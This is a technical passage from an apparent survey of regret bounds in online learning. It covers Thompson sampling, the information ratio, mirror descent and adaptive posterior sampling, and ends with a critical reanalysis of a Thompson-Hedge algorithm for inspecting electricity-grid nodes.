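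Repeated swaps lead to the worst arrangement. If a sequence has k zeros and at least as many ones, regret is largest when the sequence starts with k pairs, each either 01 or 10, and ends with the remaining ones. The adversary thus keeps the counts of zeros and ones nearly equal for as long as it can. For seven bits with two zeros, 0101111 and 1001111 are two of the four worst sequences.

Lewi and colleagues prove that the regret on these sequences grows as √k. The coin-tossing form gives the constant for large k. The learner makes half an error on average on the first bit of each pair and slightly more than half on the second. Over all the pairs, this adds about √(k/π) errors to the benchmark's k. The final run of ones, if it is long enough, adds about √(k/π) more before the learner almost always predicts one. Over 10,000 rounds the worst total regret is about 79 errors, twice the optimal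 40 and a third more than Hedge's 59.

Regret is smallest, at most 1, when all the ones come before all the zeros. This ordering shows how easy the static benchmark can be to match. On 5,000 ones followed by 5,000 zeros, the learner keeps predicting 1 through almost the entire second half and makes nearly 5,000 errors. Either constant prediction also makes 5,000 errors, so static regret is low although dynamic regret is very large.

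For other values of q, the adversary produces a worst sequence by first keeping the share of ones near q, where always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 have about the same loss. At each step it compares (o + 1)/(z + 1) with q/(1 − q), where o and z count the ones and zeros so far. It plays 0 if the first ratio is larger, 1 if it is smaller and either bit if they are equal. At some point it stops following this rule and fills the rest of the sequence with a single bit. With q = 1/3, 100 rounds and 20 zeros, a worst sequence has ten blocks of 010 or 001, followed by 70 ones.

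The regret for general q is at most of order √(q(1 − q)T). An equalising prior shows that this order is the best possible for a fixed q. If each bit is independently 1 with probability q, both predictions have expected loss q(1 − q), so every learner has the same expected regret. In a long game that regret is about √(q(1 − q)T/(2π)). Over 10,000 rounds this is about 20 when q = 1/2 and about 4 when q = 0.01. Unlike the learner that simulates the future, the beta learner achieves this growth rate without knowing T.

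### Which priors are safe?

The proven guarantees for a learner that simulates the future require a prior that is equalising and has about as much variation as the adversary can produce. If either condition fails, regret can be high. For example, a learner that simulates no variation becomes follow-the-leader, which can have regret of T/2.

A prior that favours one expert in every future round can also cause regret proportional to T. Suppose the learner simulates a future in which expert 1 wins each round with probability 0.6, whatever has happened so far, but expert 2 wins every real round. After u rounds, expert 2 leads by u, while expert 1 wins the simulated remaining rounds by 0.2(T − u) on average. The learner mostly stays with expert 1 until about round T/6, so its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,667.

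A lopsided beta prior does less harm. A prior of Beta(60, 40) also has a mean of 0.6, but by the coin-tossing identity it works as a head start of 20 points. That head start does not grow with T, so the real bits can outweigh it.

However, some priors on a fixed success rate are unsafe. Suppose a learner is sure that the better of two experts wins 73% of rounds, but initially has no view on which expert is better. It plays exactly like Hedge with a learning rate of 1, so its regret grows in proportion to T when the experts take turns winning. The uniform beta prior avoids this because it also allows success rates close to 1/2, and an evenly matched sequence moves the posterior towards them.

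All these guarantees assume full information, as in bit prediction, where each bit reveals the loss of both predictions. To simulate only the future, the learner must know every action's real total, which bandit feedback does not reveal. The Gaussian equivalence also fails under bandit feedback, because the learner has seen some actions more often than others and can no longer multiply every draw by the same n. Terenin and Negrea leave partial feedback to future work, including how to reduce such problems to the full-information case.

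## How far does Thompson sampling go when only the chosen payoff is seen?

Under bandit feedback, an action with a low payoff can still be worth playing for what it reveals. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) compare the reward that Thompson sampling loses in each round with the information it gains. Their Bayesian guarantee assumes that the environment is drawn from a prior the learner knows, and that payoffs in different rounds are independent given the environment.

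### The information ratio

Let A* be the action with the highest mean payoff in the true environment. The entropy of the learner's posterior over A* measures how unsure it is about which action is best, and is zero when the learner is certain. The information gain in a round is the expected fall in the entropy, and the information ratio is

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gain in round t)

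In the earlier example with two environments, action A succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4, or the other way round. Before the first round, Thompson sampling picks the worse action half the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.4, so its expected regret is 0.2. The entropy starts at ln 2 = 0.693. If the learner plays A and it succeeds, the probability of the first environment rises to 2/3, and if A fails, it falls to 1/4. The average entropy afterwards is 0.607, and by symmetry B is equally informative. The information gain is therefore 0.086, and the ratio is 0.2²/0.086, or about 0.46. Once the posterior gives one environment a probability of 0.9, the ratio is only about 0.16.

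Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Γ. A regret bound follows in three steps:

1. By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in a round is at most the square root of Γ times the information gain.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the terms under them. Total expected regret is therefore at most the square root of ΓT times the total information gain.
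3. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the total gain is on average at most H, the entropy of A* under the prior.

Putting these together,

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · H · T)

### Bounding the ratio

Thompson sampling plays each action a with its posterior probability p(a) of being best. Write m(a) for the learner's current prediction of a's payoff, and m*(a) for what that prediction would become if the learner found out that a was the best action. The benchmark earns Σ_a p(a) · m*(a) on average and the learner earns Σ_a p(a) · m(a), so the expected regret in the round is

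Σ_a p(a) · (m*(a) − m(a))

The learner therefore has regret only if knowing the best action would change its payoff predictions. In that case, it also learns something about which action is best from the payoffs it sees.

Pinsker's inequality quantifies this link. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it implies that two distributions whose means differ by g have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 2g². In the example, learning that A is best would raise the prediction for A from 0.6 to 0.8. The inequality guarantees a divergence of at least 0.08, and the actual value is 0.092. The information gain is an average of such divergences, so large gaps between m*(a) and m(a) imply a large gain.

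Under full information, the learner sees all payoffs whatever it plays. The gain is then Σ_a p(a) · K(a), where K(a) is the divergence between the predicted payoffs with and without knowing that a is best. Each gap is at most √(K(a)/2), and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The regret in a round is therefore at most the square root of half the gain, so the ratio is at most 1/2 and the Bayesian regret is at most √(HT/2). Tuned Hedge has the same bound when it starts from the same prior over the best action, and it needs no model of the payoffs.

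Under bandit feedback, the learner tests action a only with probability p(a). The part of the gain that matches a's gap therefore has weight p(a)² instead of p(a). Applying Cauchy–Schwarz across the N actions makes up for this at the cost of a factor of N, so the ratio is at most N/2 and

Bayesian regret ≤ √(N · H · T / 2)

With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and a uniform prior over the best action, the bound is 339. If the prior instead gives one action a 0.9 probability of being best and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the bound falls to 165.

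A model that links the actions can reduce regret far more, because playing one action also gives information about others. If mean payoffs are linear in d known features of each action, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most d/2, however many actions there are. The table shows the effect with 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds.

| What the learner sees | Ratio at most | Regret bound, uniform prior over the best action |
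|---|---|---|
| All payoffs | 0.5 | 186 |
| Chosen payoff only, means linear in 5 features | 2.5 | 416 |
| Chosen payoff only, no link between actions | 500 | 5,877 |

### Bounds for every prior

With a uniform prior over the best action, the bandit bound grows as √(NT ln N). Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, remove the logarithm by proving that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most 14√(NT) for every prior over distributions of payoffs between 0 and 1. They also cite a result that, under some prior, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(NT)/20, so no algorithm can improve on the order √(NT) for all priors.

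Their proof uses the fact that, given the history, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution. Suppose someone gives each action a score that depends only on the history. The truly best action and the action that Thompson sampling plays then have the same expected score. Regret in a round therefore splits into two parts:

- the true mean of the best action minus its score
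- the score of the played action minus its true mean

Bubeck and Liu give each action an optimistic score, which is its average payoff after n plays plus a bonus of √(ln(T/(Nn))/n), or no bonus once T/(Nn) is below 1. The score is seldom far below the action's true mean, so the first part totals at most 6√(NT). The bonus shrinks as the learner plays the action more often, which limits the second part to 7.6√(NT). These scores appear only in the proof, not in Thompson sampling itself.

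The constant of 14 is large. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 4,427. Under a uniform prior, it is smaller than the entropy bound only when ln N exceeds 392.

A prior can also contain information about the payoffs, which the entropy H leaves out. Bubeck and Liu study a problem with two actions in which the learner knows both mean payoffs but not which action has which. If the means differ by Δ, a version of Thompson sampling that first tries each action once has regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ for every T. The entropy bound still grows as √T in this case, because it uses one upper limit on the ratio for all rounds, while the actual ratio shrinks as the posterior becomes more certain.

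Regret compares the learner with someone who already knows the best action. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, instead compare Thompson sampling with the best policy that starts from the same prior. A mistake is a round in which the learner doesn't play the best action. They prove that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, if the actions are independent under the prior and each one changes only when the learner plays it. The result confirms a conjecture from 2014, and they credit the proof to an early version of the AI model GPT-5.6.

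In the earlier one-round example, with a prior probability of 0.9, Thompson sampling makes 0.18 mistakes on average and always choosing the likelier action makes 0.1, which is already close to this factor. The theorem also holds for regret when every mistake reduces the expected payoff by the same amount, as when one action succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time. The theorem does not cover an adversary who changes the payoffs of actions that the learner is not playing.

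### A prior over the whole sequence

Bubeck, Koren and colleagues noticed in their work on convex losses that the proof of the information ratio bound does not need payoffs in different rounds to be independent. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2019) builds on this by using a prior over the adversary's entire sequence of losses, with any dependence between rounds and between actions. A* is now the best action in hindsight, and Thompson sampling plays each action with the posterior probability that it is A*.

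Under full information, their version of the Pinsker argument is very short. Let p_t be the learner's probabilities before round t and p_{t+1} its probabilities after seeing the losses. The expected regret in the round equals the expected value of

Σ_a (p_t(a) − p_{t+1}(a)) · loss_t(a)

The learner's expected regret in a round is limited by how much that round changes its beliefs. Pinsker's inequality bounds this change in terms of the information gain, so the information ratio is again at most 1/2.

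Bubeck and Sellke also improve the bound for cases in which the best action loses little. If L* is the total loss of the best action, Thompson sampling with full information has a Bayesian regret of at most

√(2 · E[L*] · H) + 2H

With 10 actions, a uniform prior over A* and an expected L* of 100, this bound is about 26 for any number of rounds, compared with 107 for the ordinary bound at 10,000 rounds. Under bandit feedback, the proven bound is of order √(N · E[L*] · ln T) + N ln T. The proofs replace Pinsker's inequality, which gives the same limit whether losses are large or small, with an inequality that takes their size into account.

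These are still averages over a prior that the learner must know, and regret on individual sequences can be large even when the prior is right. Bubeck and Sellke give an example with two actions. Action 1 loses 1 in each of the first T/3 rounds, while action 2 loses nothing. After that, two endings are equally likely. In the first, neither action loses anything more, so action 2 is best overall. In the second, action 2 loses 1 in every remaining round, so action 1 is best overall.

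The learner knows all this in advance, but Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is best in hindsight. It therefore plays action 1 half the time during the first T/3 rounds, although action 1 is certain to lose in every one of them. With the first ending, its regret is T/6. With the second, its regret is about −T/6, because it switches to action 1 as soon as it sees action 2 lose. The average is close to zero, so the Bayesian guarantee holds, but half of all runs have regret proportional to T. A learner that minimised its expected loss would play action 2 for the first T/3 rounds and action 1 afterwards, losing nothing with either ending.

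### A fixed model on a changing sequence

A prior over all possible sequences is hard to specify and update. The usual versions of Thompson sampling assume fixed success rates instead, and an adversary can exploit this assumption.

Suppose the learner considers two cases equally likely: either A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, or the reverse. In fact, A's payoff is 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, while B's is 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds.

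1. In round one, the learner plays each action with probability 1/2 and earns 0.5 on average.
2. It then sees either a success with A or a failure with B. Both are nine times as likely if A is the better action, so its probability of playing A rises to 0.9.
3. In round two only B pays, and the learner earns 0.1 on average.
4. It then sees either a failure with A or a success with B. Both point the other way by the same factor, so its probabilities return to 1/2 and the cycle repeats.

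The learner earns 0.3 per round, while playing either action every time would earn 0.5. Its static regret is therefore 0.2T, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. If its model were right, its total expected regret would be about 0.73, no matter how long the game lasted.

The Bayesian bounds apply to this learner, but they average over the sequences its model can produce. Under the model, the alternating sequence has probability 0.09^T, which is below 10^(−100) for 100 rounds, so large regret on it barely changes the average. Minimax duality does not turn these bounds into a worst-case guarantee, because it needs a bound for every prior over sequences.

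Bandit feedback creates a further problem because the learner sees the payoffs of different actions at different times. If all payoffs rise or fall together, an action tried mostly in good times can look better than one tried mostly in bad times. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) reports an experiment in which average payoffs changed but the gap between the best action and the others did not, and Thompson sampling's regret grew almost linearly. The Tsallis-INF algorithm, which like Exp3 is a form of mirror descent, had only logarithmic regret in such environments, as Zimmert (2020) notes in *Adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*.

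### From Bayesian bounds to mirror descent

Mirror descent keeps a list x_t of probabilities over actions. After each round, it estimates the loss of every action and moves to the probabilities y that minimise

η · (estimated loss under y) + D(y, x_t)

Here D is the Bregman divergence of a convex function called the potential. The first term favours actions with low estimated losses, and the second discourages large moves. If the potential is the negative entropy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the algorithm is Exp3.

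The standard bound on mirror descent's worst-case regret has two terms. One is the range of the potential divided by η. The other is η/2 times the sum of the rounds' "stability" terms, which measure how strongly the loss estimates can move the learner.

Zimmert and Lattimore (2019), in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*, replace the mirror descent update with Bayes' rule and prove that Bayesian regret satisfies the same bound. For N-armed bandits, the resulting algorithm is Thompson sampling. In each round, the mirror descent update minimises the expression above, so the posterior cannot give it a lower value. The proof can therefore replace the update with the posterior, with an added term equal to the divergence between the new and old posteriors, divided by η. On average, these divergences sum to at most the range of the potential. With the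 entropy potential, each expected divergence equals the information gain.

Thompson sampling does not use a potential, so the bound holds for all potentials at once and the analyst can pick the best one. Lattimore and Szepesvári had already picked the Tsallis entropy, which uses square roots of probabilities instead of logarithms. This choice bounds the regret by √(2NT) for every prior, about a tenth of Bubeck and Liu's bound. Comparing Thompson sampling with mirror descent also led Zimmert and Lattimore to better loss estimates for mirror descent, which then has a worst-case regret of at most √(2NT) plus a term proportional to N.

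Lattimore and György (2020) prove in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* that if a problem has a low information ratio, mirror descent with suitable loss estimates and exploration has the same bound on its worst-case regret as the best Bayesian analysis gives on average. This does not make Thompson sampling safe against an adversary, even though mirror descent can be used to analyse it. They point out that worst-case regret is the stronger criterion, so deriving worst-case bounds from Bayesian analysis is more useful than the reverse. Unlike a duality argument, their theorem identifies the algorithm. It also covers problems in which regret must grow faster than √T, by allowing powers other than the square in the ratio.

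In each round, Lattimore and György's algorithm solves an optimisation problem to decide how to explore and how to turn observations into loss estimates. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022), which modifies this method, calls it exploration by optimisation. The problem is convex but may have infinitely many dimensions, so Lattimore and György do not guarantee that a computer can solve it quickly. For N-armed bandits, however, they obtain an efficient algorithm with a worst-case regret of at most √(2NT).

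### Choosing a worst-case belief each round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, keep Bayes' rule but drop the fixed prior. In each round, the learner constructs a new belief about the mean payoffs in that round and about A*, the action to which its regret will refer. It chooses the belief that maximises what Xu and Zeevi call the algorithmic information ratio:

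expected regret − (information gain)/η − KL(belief about A*, q)/η

The criterion is a difference, although it is called a ratio. Its first two terms depend on the probabilities p with which the learner plays each action. The reference distribution q carries over what the learner has learned so far. The maximising belief describes an environment in which the learner loses a lot of reward and learns little about A*, but the last term keeps the belief about A* close to q.

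Their main algorithm, Adaptive Posterior Sampling, works as follows:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Find the belief that maximises the criterion, using the current probabilities as both p and q.
3. Draw an action from the current probabilities and observe its payoff.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, and use the posterior probabilities of A* as the probabilities for the next round.

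The learner discards everything else in the belief, including what it implied about the payoffs. It therefore never becomes confident in a model of fixed success rates. Such confidence caused the linear regret on the alternating sequence.

### Why the bound covers every sequence

Fix any action a, and let q_t(a) be its probability in round t. The logarithm of q_{t+1}(a)/q_t(a), added up over all rounds, is at most ln N, because q_1(a) = 1/N and no probability exceeds 1. Now take the expected regret against a in one round and subtract the expected logarithm divided by η. Xu and Zeevi prove that the result is never larger than the maximised criterion, whatever payoffs the adversary chose for that round. This step works because the belief is a maximiser. If some payoffs gave a larger value, shifting the belief towards them would raise the criterion further. Adding up the rounds gives

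regret ≤ ln N / η + (expected sum of the maximised criteria)

The same argument works with a prior π as the starting distribution, and ln N then becomes ln(1/π(a)), as it does in Hedge.

If the expected regret in a round is r and the information ratio is Γ, the information gain is r²/Γ. The criterion is then at most r − r²/(ηΓ), which is never more than ηΓ/4. This bound applies directly to a learner that chooses its probabilities to minimise the maximised criterion. Xu and Zeevi call this variant Adaptive Minimax Sampling and describe it as a simpler implementation of Lattimore and György's method. Its worst-case regret is at most √(Γ · T · ln N), where Γ is the ratio under the best choice of probabilities. For N-armed bandits Γ is at most N/2, so the bound equals Thompson sampling's Bayesian bound under a uniform prior.

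Adaptive Posterior Sampling has a larger constant. The ratio for Thompson sampling relies on the learner's probabilities matching its belief about A*, but the worst-case belief may differ from the probabilities the learner is already using. Xu and Zeevi allow for this mismatch and still obtain regret of order √(NT ln N). For payoffs of 0 or 1, they simplify the algorithm and prove a bound of 2√(2(N+2) · T · ln N).

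The next table gives the bounds for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Type of regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior over the best action (Russo and Van Roy) | Bayesian | 339 |
| Thompson sampling, any prior (Bubeck and Liu) | Bayesian | 4,427 |
| Thompson sampling, any prior (Tsallis entropy) | Bayesian | 447 |
| Exp3 | Worst case | 679 |
| Mirror descent (Zimmert and Lattimore) | Worst case | 927 |
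| Mirror descent (Lattimore and György) | Worst case | 447 |
| Adaptive Minimax Sampling (Xu and Zeevi) | Worst case | 339 |
| Simplified Adaptive Posterior Sampling (Xu and Zeevi) | Worst case | 1,487 |

### The update rule and the experiments

The simplified algorithm has an explicit formula. If the learner played an action with probability p, its probability in the next round is

- (1 − e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η/p)) after a payoff of 1
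- (e^η − 1) / (e^(η/p) − 1) after a payoff of 0

The other actions share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Exp3 behaves quite differently with rarely played actions, and it also depends on whether the learner works with rewards or losses. With η = 0.1, the chosen action's next probability is:

| Probability before | Payoff | Xu and Zeevi's rule | Exp3 on rewards | Exp3 on losses |
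|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.151 | 0.232 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.996 | 0.010 |

In the last row, a single success raises a rare action's probability from 1% to more than 99% under Exp3 on rewards, because the algorithm divides the payoff by 0.01. Exp3 on losses avoids this jump, but a success leaves its probabilities unchanged. Xu and Zeevi's rule responds to successes and failures, and one success cannot raise a very rare action's probability much above η.

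Xu and Zeevi tested the rule in four simulated settings, averaging over 100 runs:

- **Fixed success rates, 16 actions.** The new rule did about as well as Thompson sampling and better than UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm.
- **An irregular sequence, 16 actions.** The payoffs were the grey levels along 16 horizontal lines of Jackson Pollock's painting *Mural*, with 2,000 values per line. The new rule beat Exp3.
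- **Sudden changes, 16 actions.** The success rates changed after rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The new rule's dynamic regret was several times lower than Exp3's. It roughly matched a version of Thompson sampling that knew when the changes would come and restarted each time.
- **Gradual changes, 4 actions.** The mean payoffs followed sine curves for 4,000 rounds. The new rule did best, and ordinary Thompson sampling was slow to notice when the best action changed.

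The worst-case theorem does not explain these encouraging results. For 16 actions and 2,000 rounds, the theorem uses a learning rate of about 0.006, while the rates in the painting experiment ranged from 0.1 to 5. At 0.1, the corresponding bound is larger than the 2,000 points available. The best learning rate also varied between settings, and Xu and Zeevi chose the ranges after some initial tuning. The painting is irregular, but it was not designed to defeat the algorithm. The theorem also bounds only static regret, so it does not guarantee the low dynamic regret in the experiment with sudden changes.

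## How does the Thompson-Hedge algorithm combine the two methods?

Thompson-Hedge, which Xu and colleagues designed for the electricity grid problem, uses Thompson sampling to handle the unknown attack rates and Hedge to handle the adversary's unknown costs. Adaptive Posterior Sampling instead constructs a single belief each round that covers everything the learner does not know.

### The model

Each day the defender inspects one of N nodes. The number of attacks at node a follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate λ(a), with any count above m recorded as m. The adversary sets c_t(a), the cost of one attack at node a on day t. The defender's reward is the damage it prevents, which is the number of attacks at the inspected node times the cost per attack. Costs lie between 0 and 1/m, so the reward never exceeds 1.

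At the end of each day, the defender sees the costs at all nodes, but it sees the number of attacks only at the node it inspected. This is more than bandit feedback and less than full information, because the defender knows one of the two factors in the reward for every other node.

The prior for each rate is a gamma distribution, Gamma(α, β), with mean α/β. After a count of k attacks, the update adds k to α and 1 to β. For example, a day with three attacks changes a Gamma(2, 1) prior, with mean 2, to Gamma(5, 2), with mean 2.5, while a day without attacks changes it to Gamma(2, 2), with mean 1. The update is exact for an ordinary Poisson count but not for a recorded count of m, because the true count may be higher. If m = 4 and the true rate is 6, the recorded counts average 3.77, and the learner's belief about the rate settles at 3.77 instead of 6.

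Xu and colleagues bound the Bayesian sup regret against the dynamic benchmark, for costs that respect the variation budget V_T.

### The algorithm

Hedge needs a reward for every node. Exp3 would supply the missing ones with importance-weighted estimates, but Thompson-Hedge uses draws from the posterior. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw an attack rate for every node from its current gamma distribution.
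2. Inspect a node with probability proportional to its Hedge weight.
3. Observe the costs at all nodes and the number of attacks at the inspected node.
4. Work out each node's implied reward, which is the average number of attacks at the drawn rate times the node's cost. Multiply the node's weight by the exponential of the learning rate times this reward.
5. Update the gamma distribution of the inspected node.

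After every Δ rounds, Hedge restarts with equal weights. The gamma distributions carry over, because the attack rates do not change.

Thompson-Hedge uses the posterior draw only to fill in missing rewards, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling uses it to choose the action. The learner instead chooses its action according to the weights that Hedge has built up since the last restart, so one unusual draw has little effect. Over a long batch the draws largely average out, so the weights roughly follow the posterior means.

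### Why Hedge restarts

Suppose there are two actions and 10,000 rounds. For the first 5,000 rounds, the first action earns 1 per round and the second earns 0, and then the rewards swap. Without restarts, Hedge stays with the first action for almost the whole second half, and its dynamic regret is about 5,000. If it restarts every 411 rounds, with a learning rate suited to batches of that length, its dynamic regret is about 660. Most of that regret comes from having to relearn which action is better after each restart.

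Variation budgets and the restarting method come from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013). A variation budget limits the total amount of change but not its pattern, so the adversary may make a few large changes or many small ones. The method restarts the learner at the beginning of each batch, so a longer batch gives the learner more data, but the older data can become less relevant.

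The learner has to know V_T in advance to choose the best batch length. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) shows that, when the learner chooses points and incurs convex losses, a method with low static regret on every time interval reaches nearly the same rate without knowing V_T. *Online Optimization* (2015) uses another approach, in which a learner with exact feedback measures the variation as it happens. The grid defender could do this too, since it sees all the losses.

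### Two problems in the printed algorithm

In the algorithm as printed, the weight update uses the inspected node's cost for every node. Suppose the draws imply an average of 1.5 attacks at node A and 0.8 at node B, and one attack costs 0.10 at A and 0.25 at B. The implied rewards should be 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, so B should gain weight relative to A. The printed rule gives these values instead:

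| Inspected node | Cost used for both nodes | Implied reward of A | Implied reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.200 |

A gains on B in both cases. The printed rule always favours the node with the higher drawn rate, however low the cost of its attacks. If the rates were known and the costs never changed, the rule would settle on A and lose 0.05 per round indefinitely. The rule is probably misprinted, because the Hedge bound that Xu and colleagues rely on requires each node's own reward.

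The second problem is that the learning rate is too low, so Hedge learns too slowly within each batch. For the Hedge bound, Xu and colleagues cite the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), which uses a learning rate of √(ln N / (2T)) for a game of T rounds. Under restarts each game lasts only Δ rounds, so the formula should use Δ, but the printed algorithm keeps T. In the example with the swap after 5,000 rounds, this raises the regret from about 660 to about 2,600.

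The mistake also changes how fast regret can grow with T. After each restart, Hedge can lose about ln N divided by the learning rate before it settles on the best action. With the printed learning rate, this loss is of order √T, and for a fixed budget there are about T^(1/3) restarts. Total regret can therefore grow as T^(5/6), faster than the T^(2/3) in the theorem. The bound below applies to the algorithm with both problems corrected.

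### The bound when the rates are known

If the defender knows the attack rates, it can calculate every node's mean reward at the end of each day, which gives Hedge full information. The regret then has two parts, as in the 2013 paper on restarts.

The average number of attacks is at most m, so a change of v in a node's cost changes its mean reward by at most mv. Let V_j be the total variation within batch j. During the batch, the mean reward of the node that was best at the start falls by at most mV_j, and no other node's rises by more than mV_j, so the starting node is never more than 2mV_j behind the current best. The best fixed node does at least as well over the batch, so it falls short of the dynamic benchmark by at most 2ΔmV_j over Δ rounds. Over all batches, the shortfall is at most 2ΔmV_T.

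The textbook theorem bounds Hedge's regret against the best fixed node in a batch by 2√2 · √(Δ ln N). There are at most T/Δ + 1 batches, including a possible incomplete batch at the end.

Together,

regret ≤ (T/Δ + 1) · 2√2 · √(Δ ln N) + 2ΔmV_T

Longer batches reduce the first term's main part and increase the second. Write X for (m V_T ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). At the batch length

Δ₀ = (ln N)^(1/3) · (T / (mV_T))^(2/3)

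the quantities T√(ln N / Δ₀) and Δ₀mV_T both equal X. The learner rounds Δ₀ up to a whole number, which at most doubles it if Δ₀ is at least 1. If Δ₀ is also at most T, the terms are bounded as follows:

- T/Δ batches of Hedge: 2√2 · X
- the extra batch: 2√2 · √(2Δ₀ ln N), which is at most 4X
- drift: 2 · 2Δ₀ · mV_T = 4X

Adding them gives

regret ≤ (8 + 2√2) · (m V_T ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The constant is about 10.8, partly because the textbook's version of the Hedge bound is four times as large as √(Δ ln N / 2).

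### A simpler rule does better when the rates are known

A defender who knows the rates can meet this benchmark without Hedge by inspecting the node that had the highest mean reward the day before. Campolongo and Orabona (2021), in *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning*, prove that this greedy rule has dynamic regret of about V_T when the learner sees each round's losses exactly.

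The same argument applies to the grid. Let M_t be the highest mean reward on day t, and v_t the largest change in any node's mean reward since the day before. Yesterday's best node had a mean reward of M_{t−1} and now has at least M_{t−1} − v_t, so today's regret is at most M_t − M_{t−1} + v_t. Summing these bounds cancels every M except the first and last, so the total regret is at most mV_T + 1.

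Apart from the added 1, this is always smaller than the restarted Hedge bound, because mV_T is at most T. The greedy rule is weak against the static benchmark, because it always inspects the wrong node when two nodes alternate as the best. Follow-the-leader can fail in the same way.

The rate of T^(2/3) is therefore higher than necessary for this version of the problem. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) shows that the best achievable dynamic regret under full information is about (ΛVT)^(1/3) + V, where Λ is the total variance of the losses and V is the total change in their means. Λ can be of order T when the losses are noisy, which gives the V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) rate, but only V remains when there is no noise. In the grid problem the noise is in the attack counts, which a defender who already knows the attack rates doesn't need.

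### The theorem for unknown rates

The main theorem of Xu and colleagues states that Thompson-Hedge satisfies the same bound when the rates are unknown:

Bayesian sup regret ≤ (8 + 2√2) · (m V_T ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The right-hand side does not depend on the prior, so a defender with a vague gamma prior gets the same guarantee as one with a precise prior or one who knows the rates exactly. According to the theorem, having to learn the rates does not increase the bound, and the proof has to justify this.

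Xu and colleagues compare their result with Rexp3, the version of Exp3 with restarts from *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014). If V is the variation in mean rewards, Rexp3's worst-case dynamic regret is of order

(N ln N · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

In the grid problem, V is at most mV_T, so the new bound is smaller by a factor of N^(1/3), apart from constants. This factor is about 2.2 for 11 nodes and 2.7 for 20 nodes.

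However, the two algorithms receive different feedback. Rexp3 works under bandit feedback, where Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor N^(1/3). In their proof, the adversary divides the game into batches and, in each batch, makes one randomly chosen action slightly better than the rest. The advantage is too small for the learner to find the good action reliably before the batch ends.

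Bandit feedback can also hide a change completely, even without noise. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) points out that a poor action can become the best one while the payoff of the action the learner is playing stays the same. Wei and colleagues prove that a single change of this kind can force regret of order √T on any bandit algorithm, while a learner with full information can keep its regret constant.

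The grid defender sees every cost, so the adversary cannot make a node more valuable without the defender noticing. If the theorem is right, the gain of N^(1/3) comes from this extra information, and Thompson-Hedge does not improve on Rexp3 on the problem Rexp3 was designed for.

### The bound on real grid data

Xu and colleagues apply the model to a grid with N = 11 nodes and at most m = 4 attacks per node per day. They state that the variation of the costs is about T/(100m), or 0.0025T, but the figures in their table of grid data rise by about 0.0265 per day, which is about ten times as much. The bound is about 6.9T with a variation of 0.0265T and about 3.1T with 0.0025T. Both are above the trivial bound of T, so neither is informative.

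The next table shows how slowly the costs would have to change for the bound to be informative for 11 nodes. Its last column gives the greedy rule's bound for a defender who knows the rates.

| Total variation in rewards, mV_T | Batch length in days | Thompson-Hedge bound | Greedy rule, known rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.106T (table of grid data) | 6 | 6.9T | 0.106T + 1 |
| 0.01T (figure in the text) | 29 | 3.1T | 0.01T + 1 |
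| 0.001T | 134 | 1.4T | 0.001T + 1 |
| 0.0001T | 622 | 0.67T | 0.0001T + 1 |

In general, the bound is below T only when

mV_T < T / (1,270 · ln N)

For 11 nodes and m = 4, the bound is informative only if V_T is less than about T/12,200. The variation in the data's costs is more than 300 times this limit. If V_T stayed fixed at 1, which allows one node's cost to swing four times between zero and its maximum, the bound would become informative after about 33 years of daily inspections.

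Better constants would not make the bound useful on these data. With the sharper Hedge bound and two-day batches, the same argument gives about 1.2T. The batches are short because the costs change quickly, and Hedge can learn very little in two days, or even in six.

The variation in the data also grows in proportion to T, so the bound does too. This is partly unavoidable, since Campolongo and Orabona show that when the budget is proportional to T, an adversary can force dynamic regret proportional to T even on a learner who sees all the losses. The greedy rule's bound of 0.106T is also linear, but it guarantees that a defender who knows the rates loses no more than about a tenth of the maximum daily reward on average.

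### The simulations

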